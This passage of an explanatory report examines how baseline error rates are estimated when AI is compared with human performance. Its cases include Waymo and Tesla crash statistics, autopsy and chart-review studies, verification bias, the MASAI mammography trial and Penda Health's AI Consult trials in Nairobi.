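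Some signs of severity, such as a tow, mean different things for a fleet and a private owner. A private car usually needs a tow because it won't drive, whereas a robotaxi may need one because a light knock has disabled a sensor. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the federal files in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When Jang counted every crash with a tow as severe, collisions while reversing made up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of those reversing collisions qualified as severe.

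The main drawback of this repair is that it excludes so many crashes. Waymo's fleet took hundreds of millions of miles to reach about 80 airbag crashes, and a smaller fleet would have too few to compare. Researchers can't make up for the missing data by assuming that severe crashes decline in proportion to minor ones. Scanlon and colleagues urge caution about such extrapolation because severe and minor crashes often have different causes.

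### Cutting the fleet's record down to what a person would have reported

Teoh and colleagues wanted to include less severe crashes without guessing how many people hadn't reported theirs, so they left the human record as it was and removed incidents from the companies' record to match. They began with 1,692 federal reports, which described 977 separate incidents because many were duplicates. They dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a person was driving, and two more with unusable descriptions.

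For each of the remaining 736 incidents, the researchers read the company's written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police. They tried to ignore the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. If two of the three researchers agreed, their answer stood, and all three discussed the remaining cases. The answer was always yes if an airbag had inflated, and usually no if someone had complained of pain but then left the scene.

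They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted the maybes as yeses, which gave 159 reportable crashes, or 22% of the total. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these, and none was fatal. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile. Counting the maybes raised Waymo's rate, which would be 0.50 per million miles, or 88% below the human rate, with only its 25 definite yeses.

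The next table shows how the treatment of the records changes the result for the same 50 million miles.

| Treatment | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use both records as they stand | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Add unreported human crashes (60% of damage-only, 32% of injury) | 7.4 | 8.6 | 13% lower |
| Add unreported human crashes (69.7% of damage-only, 32% of injury) | 7.4 | 10.6 | 30% lower |
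| Keep only the Waymo crashes that a person would have reported | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Keep only the reportable Waymo crashes with a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The weakness of this repair is that it relies on judgement, but the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed about 45% of the Waymo incidents they coded as not reportable for Waymo's crash rate to match the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. The researchers found 64, so the other 139 would have to be among the 308 incidents they dismissed.

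Teoh and colleagues did one check of their own, on whether the federal report mentioned the police. It did for 68% of the incidents coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no. They infer that companies may have involved the police even less often than the coding implies, which would make their result conservative. The percentages don't clearly support that, because they imply about 180 incidents with some police involvement, slightly more than the 159 that the researchers judged reportable. That total supports the rough size of the estimate, although a police officer at the scene doesn't always file a report.

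Jang repeated the coding with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and written rules about what makes a crash reportable. The model coded 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, which would still be 61% below the human rate. Jang regards the model's share as a minimum, because some companies' accounts omit facts given elsewhere in the same report. The model coded 18% of crashes with an inflated airbag as not reportable because the account did not mention the airbag. The IIHS researchers avoided that error by checking the airbag entry as well as the account.

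Companies write these accounts, and their wording may influence anyone who codes them. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Based on the accounts, the model classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them, even though Jang had instructed it to ignore fault. This discrepancy matters more for claims about which car hit which than for the overall crash rate.

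Teoh and colleagues report one such pattern. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on two crashes. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that reduction includes zero.

### How local police records change the answer

In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin their rate was 3% higher, although that figure is based on just two crashes in about half a million miles. Separating injury crashes from the rest suggests that the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco has more to do with police records than with driving.

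| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, all reportable | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Phoenix, with a known injury | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% lower |
| Phoenix, the rest | 0.85 | 3.3 | 74% lower |
| San Francisco, all reportable | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| San Francisco, with a known injury | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco, the rest | 1.25 | 1.1 | About 11% higher |

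The results for injury crashes are almost the same in the two cities, though Waymo had only seven in Phoenix and five in San Francisco. The difference comes from less serious crashes. According to police files, Phoenix drivers have three times as many of these per mile as San Francisco drivers. More than half of the police-reported crashes in San Francisco involve injuries, compared with only 29% in Phoenix.

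Drivers in the San Francisco area may really have fewer minor crashes, but the record is suspect for two reasons. Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, while California's threshold is $1,000. Waymo's release notes also cite evidence from Kusano and colleagues that California's police files systematically omit crashes that only damage property. If San Francisco drivers had as many minor crashes for each injury crash as the Phoenix files show, their total rate would be about 4.4 and Waymo's would be 64% lower, much closer to the Phoenix result. This adjustment is partly unfair to the human drivers because it holds them to Arizona's lower threshold.

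The estimates of human-driven miles have problems too. Between 2023 and 2024, the official estimate of miles driven on the relevant roads fell from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion in the Phoenix area and rose from 8.2 billion to 10.5 billion in the San Francisco area. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting. They kept the figures after checking that doing so made no substantial difference to the overall result.

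The choice of area matters even more in San Francisco. On Waymo's page, the human baseline there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Removing Waymo's 32% correction lowers its figure to about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. In Phoenix, removing the correction lowers Waymo's baseline to 1.33, exactly the IIHS figure.

The likely reason is that IIHS counted driving across the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Crashes are generally more frequent in dense districts, so Waymo's method should give a fairer match. It also makes Waymo look better, since the company's current injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 90% below its own baseline but only about 47% below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison slightly understates Waymo's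 advantage, because the 0.67 includes injuries that IIHS might have judged too slight to report.

### Using another record of human driving

Researchers can use insurance claims instead of police files. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo compared liability claims, in which other people ask a car's insurer to pay for damage or injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, which generate fewer claims than older cars.

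One advantage of insurance claims is that neither the police nor the robotaxi company decides what enters the record. But the comparison assumes that people claim as readily against a company as against another driver. They may claim more readily against a wealthy company, which would make Waymo look less safe than it is. Liability claims also depend on blame, so a car that others hit more often than it hits them will look better in claims than in a count of all its crashes. The IIHS researchers thought that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of its 64 reportable crashes. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because insurers don't generally publish their claims files.

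Commercial drivers are a closer comparison for robotaxis because they do similar work. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared automated cars in San Francisco with drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services there. Automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as the ride-hailing drivers. The results for driverless cars were early, because Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles in the city and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Waymo says no public data now exist for making this comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

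Some researchers have instead put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars, which can capture crashes that drivers never mention to anyone. These studies are the closest driving equivalent of the thorough hospital chart reviews that Classen and colleagues carried out. But they are expensive to run on a large scale, and Teoh and colleagues note that the data are often hard to obtain or limited to one place and period.

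Teoh and colleagues argue that agreement between methods with different weaknesses strengthens the overall finding. That is reasonable, since an error in the estimate of unreported crashes can't affect a count of airbags, and a biased reader of crash accounts can't affect an insurance claim. But the methods aren't fully independent, because they all use Waymo's own mileage figures, and all but the insurance studies also use crash reports that Waymo wrote.

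### Mileage, roads, passengers and deaths

No federal rule requires companies to report how far their automated cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the favourable results apply to Waymo alone. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate without the company's mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the federal reports are useful for spotting incidents but can't support a comparison without a measure of exposure. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The researchers recommend that NHTSA require mileage by month and location, because reading every crash account by hand will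 soon become impractical.

Jang compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This doesn't require mileage, so Jang could include every company. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was lower for driverless cars, at between a fifth and just over half of the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions. But a fleet may have a low share of single-vehicle crashes because it has many crashes of other kinds, so the method can't show whether its cars are safer.

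Differences in the roads also remain after the repairs. Both IIHS and Waymo left out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove little or not at all. On the other roads, nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder. Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this, because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit. They also couldn't adjust for the time of day.

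Robotaxis often drive empty, with no passengers to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty Waymo car. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which Waymo's car had passengers. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as crashes with occupied ones, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would have been about 74% below the human rate instead of 81% below. Jang found a larger effect on the share of severe crashes that injured someone. That share was much lower for driverless cars than for human drivers, and empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

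Waymo replies that its count of airbag crashes shows a similar reduction and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. That is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the result. An empty car is a benefit if it replaces one with a driver in it, but less of one if it makes a trip that nobody would otherwise have made. At Waymo's current injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

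Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in the study period is therefore weak evidence that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only three, drivers with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo says that it doesn't yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths and doesn't report them separately.

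The company also cites its reconstruction of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests can indicate what the software might do in situations that have killed people before, but not how often it would create new deadly situations.

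All of these results compare Waymo with human drivers as a whole, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating that average doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

### Tesla's comparisons

In its quarterly safety reports for 2018 to 2023, Tesla compared the average number of miles its cars drove between crashes with Autopilot on and with it off. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla counted a crash in either group only if an airbag or another active restraint deployed. The cars supplied the data for both groups, so this comparison largely avoided the unequal recording that makes Waymo's comparison difficult.

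Tesla's comparison had problems with both the driving it covered and the way it sorted the results. Before November 2022, drivers used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile than on city streets. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) examined a further problem. Tesla had at first divided driving without Autopilot into two groups, with and without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In January 2023 it revised its past reports and merged the two groups.

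The merged crash rate should lie between the two original rates, and closer to the one that covers more miles. Automatic emergency braking comes on by default each time someone starts a Tesla, so most miles should have been driven with safety features. But the merged rate was usually close to the rate without them. For the first quarter of 2020, the original rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with safety features and 64.1 without. The merged rate was 61.3, which would mean that Teslas had driven about six times as far without the features as with them. In 8 of the 11 quarters that Goodall could check, the merged rate was higher than both original rates.

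The revision made Autopilot look better. In that quarter of 2020, its revised rate was 20.6 crashes per 100 million miles, which was 53% below the original rate for cars with safety features but 66% below the merged rate. Goodall considered whether Tesla had defined its categories in an unusual way or had left some crashes of cars with safety features out of the revised figures. The reports gave only rates, not the numbers of crashes and miles, so Goodall couldn't tell which explanation was right.

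## Medicine: finding missed errors by looking again

A missed diagnosis usually leaves no trace at the time, because the doctor who missed it doesn't know. Even an unreported car crash leaves dents and often a witness. But a doctor who mistakes a blood clot in the lung for a chest infection writes "chest infection" in the notes and prescribes antibiotics, and the entry looks the same as it would for someone who really had one. If the patient gets worse and goes to another hospital, the first doctor may never hear of it.

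WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a heart defect that was nearly missed. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients without a doctor present, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri credited an AI tool that double-checks her work, and said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". Her notes would then have contained nothing about the sound, so even a careful reader of them could not have spotted the mistake.

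Researchers who want to know an old error rate in medicine therefore have to re-examine the body or the notes, or check what later happened to the patient.

### Autopsies

In an autopsy, a pathologist can compare what killed a patient with what the doctors were treating. Kaveh Shojania, who wrote AHRQ PSNet's *Autopsy Revelation*, and his colleagues systematically reviewed 53 autopsy series from studies published between 1966 and 2002. In the median series, 23.5% of autopsies revealed a major error, meaning a missed diagnosis involving the main cause of death, and 9% revealed one that had probably affected the outcome.

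Clinicians often object that doctors request autopsies for the patients whose diagnosis was in doubt. The reviewers therefore estimated how the error rate would change with the share of deaths examined. A US hospital of the time that autopsied 5% of the patients who died there, roughly the national average, could expect to find major errors in 24.4% of those autopsies. If it autopsied every patient who died, it could expect to find them in 8.4%. A hospital that used 24.4% as its old error rate would overstate the rate almost threefold, and any AI system it then bought would look better than it was.

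The 8.4% is an extrapolation, since hardly any hospital autopsies everyone who dies. Some evidence suggests that the selection of cases for autopsy matters less than clinicians think. A Belgian intensive care unit that autopsied 93% of its dead still found important missed diagnoses in 26% of them, although intensive care patients are unusually hard to diagnose. Studies have also found that doctors are bad at predicting which autopsies will reveal something unexpected.

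As doctors request fewer autopsies and keep them for more puzzling cases, the recorded error rate can also stay level while diagnosis improves. According to AHRQ PSNet, studies that followed the same institutions for 30 to 40 years generally found no change in how often autopsies revealed important missed diagnoses. But when reviewers adjusted for the autopsy rate, the country and the mix of cases, they found that major errors fell by about 19% per decade.

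Autopsies also reveal nothing about patients who survived a missed diagnosis. *The vanishing nonforensic autopsy* (Shojania and Burton, 2008) reported that hospitals now rarely perform autopsies, so a hospital is unlikely to have enough of them to set a baseline for a new AI system.

### Rereading the notes

Auditors who read patients' notes can check living patients, and many more of them. Classen and colleagues showed that this finds much more harm than voluntary reports do. A recent example comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Njeri's colleagues there are clinical officers with three years of academic training. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records of visits from 2024 in which a clinician had asked an early version of the clinics'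 AI tool for advice.

The physicians saw a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes, and in 9% they judged the possible harm severe or life-threatening. About half of the concerns involved an inappropriate medicine. In 42%, the clinician had failed to consider a critical alternative diagnosis.

An auditor of this kind judges care by how it was documented. The physicians had safety concerns about 14% of the notes they rated as high quality and 63% of those they rated as totally inadequate. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in care, because someone who writes carelessly may also examine patients carelessly. But a clinician who listened to a patient's chest and didn't write it down looks the same on paper as one who never listened. A clinician who made the wrong diagnosis can also write a full and convincing note.

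The same physicians found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8% of the AI tool's responses. It would be unfair to compare this with the 37% and conclude that the AI was about five times safer than the clinicians, because the AI was commenting on a history and examination that a clinician had already written up. A more informative comparison is between the 67 visits in which clinicians adopted some or all of the potentially harmful advice and the 118 in which the tool removed or reduced an existing risk. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

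### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Some missed diagnoses become apparent without an audit because the disease gets worse. Breast screening programmes count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a woman's screening found nothing and before her next one is due, or within two years if it was her last. A programme can count them years later if it can match its list of screened women to later diagnoses.

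Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) explains that interval cancers include both tumours that radiologists overlooked and tumours that are newly developed. The count also leaves out slow-growing tumours that a radiologist overlooked but that caused no symptoms before the next screening. If a radiologist finds one at that screening, it is recorded as a success. The interval cancer rate is therefore a poor measure of how many cancers a programme misses. It is more useful for comparing two similar groups of women, because they should develop new cancers equally often.

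### Estimating the harm in a whole country

A developer with no local audit may turn to a national figure. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, 371,000 of whom die. The researchers calculated these figures from earlier studies, multiplying the number of people who get each disease by the share whom doctors misdiagnose and harm, rather than counting individual cases.

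For stroke, the researchers started with 952,000 cases a year. Clinical studies suggested that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 17.5% of them, or about 166,000. They estimated that 9.8% of all stroke patients suffer serious harm from this, or about 94,000. They did the same for 14 other infections, cancers and diseases of the blood vessels, and used average error rates for the less common diseases in those three groups. This gave a total of 603,000 people seriously harmed. Earlier research had attributed 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis to these groups, so they divided 603,000 by 0.758 to cover all diseases.

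Newman-Toker and colleagues give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. When they counted only patients whose main hospital diagnosis was the disease in question, the total fell to 549,000, below that range. Earlier estimates had run from 40,000 to 4 million. Some of the inputs are uncertain. The share of errors that lead to serious harm comes from five studies covering a total of 1,216 errors. The error rate for colorectal cancer could be anywhere from 8.4% to 47.7%, depending mostly on how long a delay has to be before researchers call it an error.

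The researchers checked their result against autopsies. Their main estimate implies that misdiagnosis contributed to 14.1% of US deaths, while hospital autopsies suggest 8.4% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 13.1%). They had expected the autopsy figure to be lower, and their estimate for hospital deaths alone does fit the autopsy evidence. But across all deaths, their stricter count of 9.8% fits better. They acknowledge that experts disagree about which of these harms were preventable, and that sceptics doubt that preventing errors would add much healthy life.

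Even a precise national estimate would make a poor baseline for one clinic's AI tool. This one includes only missed and delayed diagnoses, not harm from tests and treatment that patients didn't need, so a tool that raised far more false alarms than doctors do could still look like an improvement. The rate of harm also depends on whether it is measured per case or per visit. The same research estimated serious harm at 4.4% of people with one of these dangerous diseases but only about 0.08% of visits to a doctor. A developer who compared a tool's harm per visit with the figure per case would make the tool look about fifty times safer relative to doctors just by changing the units.

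### When only positive results are checked

To decide which diagnoses were wrong, researchers need a reference standard, a test or judgement that the study treats as correct. For a suspected tumour, the standard is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of tissue. Biopsies are invasive, so doctors mostly perform them on people whose first test looked suspicious. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer.

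The resulting distortion is called verification bias. It is closely related to the selective labels problem, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. A poor reader flags 40 of those 100, along with 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy everyone the reader flagged and one in ten of the rest.

| | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
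|---|---|---|
| Flagged and biopsied | 40 | 90 |
| Not flagged but biopsied | 6 | 81 |
| Not flagged and never biopsied | 54 | 729 |
| All patients | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a reader flags, and this reader's true sensitivity is 40%. But a researcher who has only the biopsy results will see 46 cancers, 40 of them flagged, and calculate a sensitivity of 87%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader clears. The reader's true specificity is 90% (810 of 900), but in the biopsied group it is only 47% (81 of 171). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* both describe this combination of inflated sensitivity and deflated specificity. If doctors had biopsied only the flagged patients, the calculated sensitivity would have been 100%, because nobody would have confirmed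 any of the missed cancers.

Verification bias can also make a better system look worse than the old process. Suppose a developer tests an AI system on the same 1,000 scans, using an archive in which only the patients flagged by the human reader had biopsies. The system finds 70 of the 100 cancers, including 35 of the 40 that the reader found. Because biopsies confirmed only those 40, the system scores 35 out of 40, or 88%, while the reader scores 100%. The other 35 cancers the system found look like false alarms. If a hospital instead biopsied only the patients flagged by the AI, the bias would favor the AI.

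A researcher can sometimes correct the figures. If doctors chose the one in ten at random, the six cancers they found stand for about 60, which gives the true sensitivity of 40%. But six is a small number, and finding three cancers instead would have given an estimate of 57%, while finding ten would have given 29%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* reports from simulations that the usual corrections are inadequate when there are so few missed cases. Doctors also rarely choose at random, because they are more likely to biopsy a patient who has symptoms.

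Researchers can also check the remaining patients with a less invasive method. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Doctors performed an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, on 57 of them. For the other 74, the researchers checked whether any sign of a clot appeared later. Follow-up spares patients a risky procedure, but it would miss a small clot that dissolved without causing symptoms.

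### Measuring both groups afresh

The methods so far estimate an error rate from incomplete evidence. If the old process is still running, researchers can instead randomly assign patients to either the old process or the new system and follow both groups. The patients who get the old process are a concurrent control, a comparison group observed at the same time and measured in the same way. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. If researchers miss the same share of errors in both groups, the ratio between the two error rates is still correct.

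Swedish researchers did this for breast screening in a trial called MASAI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The cancer counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

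| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI support would pass if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed narrowly, since the top of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, a large benefit where radiologists are scarce.

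The trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer reported a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present those differences only descriptively.

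The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, yet the totals were 420 with AI support and 355 without. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain some of the difference in totals. The rest would be cancers that, without AI support, would have stayed undetected throughout the two-year follow-up. Some of them would probably have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives, while others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, and two years is too short to tell them apart.

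The old process in this trial was also demanding and used two radiologists with moderate to high experience, so a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram would need its own comparison. The trial used one AI system and, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes, mammography machines from one manufacturer.

### An AI second opinion in Nairobi

Breast screening looks for one disease, which eventually becomes apparent, whereas patients in general practice have hundreds of different complaints and mostly recover whatever the clinician does. For *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues measured errors in this setting by having physicians audit the work of clinicians with and without AI.

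The study tested a later version of Penda Health's tool, AI Consult. It runs in the background on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, reads the notes as a clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the control group. The tool also ran silently for the control group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

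A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which group a visit came from or what the study was about. They rated four aspects of each visit on a five-point scale, and the two lowest ratings counted as errors. The error rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits it took to avoid one error.

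| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Penda's routine records included 12 patient safety reports that staff filed during the study, five about patients of clinicians without the tool and seven about patients of clinicians with it. At the audited rate, the clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in roughly 10,000 visits. Most of those errors were probably too minor for a safety report, but anyone who compared the two groups by their reports would have thought that the AI made care slightly worse.

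The audit is also limited because the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be due to better note-writing. That can't easily explain all of it, because the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the clinicians had been getting feedback from a similar model.

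OpenAI had a stake in the result. It supplied the model inside the tool, funded the study and selected the physicians, and its staff took part in the analysis and the writing. Hiding the groups from the physicians limits how much OpenAI's choice of physicians could have biased the comparison, but an independent team would have been more reassuring.

The study also tested the software together with an effort to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda then appointed staff to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how their response to red alerts ranked against their peers'. The reductions in the table come from the seven weeks that followed. A clinic that bought the tool without making a similar effort might get the smaller effect.

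Fewer errors in the records did not clearly mean better health for patients. In a follow-up call about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than two in five patients answered the call. Patients' behaviour was also an unreliable guide to errors. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

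### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, led from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust programme in Nairobi, that tested whether the tool helped patients. The team randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group a patient belonged to, decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

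Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups drew on the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

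Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The panel audited 2,000 visits and again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. In both trials the tool improved what clinicians wrote down, but neither trial confirmed that patients recover better.

The paper's summary and NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) both describe the AI assistance as "safe". The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. But only 31 patients died or went into hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and the researchers had set no non-inferiority margin for safety. They warn against reading the similar numbers as proof of equal safety. Detecting a modest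 difference in such rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients.

### From trials to ordinary practice

The control group in a trial may not match the process as it was before AI. Penda's clinicians had used the earlier version of the tool in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024, so many of those in the later control groups had probably learned from it. Korom and colleagues found signs of such learning in the AI group, where the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. One clinician also thought that better notes were having "a ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. If the control clinicians had improved in these ways, the trials understate how much better care is than before AI. The trials would overstate the improvement if clinicians had come to rely on the tool and lost some of their skill.

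Penda was also unusual before it had any AI. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced computerised reminders and other quality checks, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Clinics without such checks may have more errors for an AI tool to prevent, but they may also lack the managers and coaches who got Penda's clinicians to act on the AI's alerts.

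The audited error rates are uncertain because the physicians often disagreed. Korom and colleagues had two physicians rate the same visit in 1,387 cases and measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29 for the four types of error. For treatment, that implies that the two physicians disagreed about whether a visit contained an error almost 40% of the time. Random disagreement tends to shrink the measured gap between two groups, so it can't explain why clinicians with the AI tool made fewer treatment errors. But it makes the absolute rates doubtful, including the 57% of visits in which clinicians without the tool were judged to have made a treatment error.

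Most medical AI has not been tested this way. Korom and colleagues note that earlier studies of language models in clinical decisions usually relied on written case descriptions. Studies that use real patients often include only those with a confirmed diagnosis. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of ways to assess thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most common bias. Researchers generally had a pathologist's diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed, and they left out lumps that doctors had only monitored, most of which were presumably harmless. AI systems trained and tested on the removed lumps probably look more accurate than they would among all patients whose lumps doctors assess.

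## Comparing two processes when nobody knows the right answer

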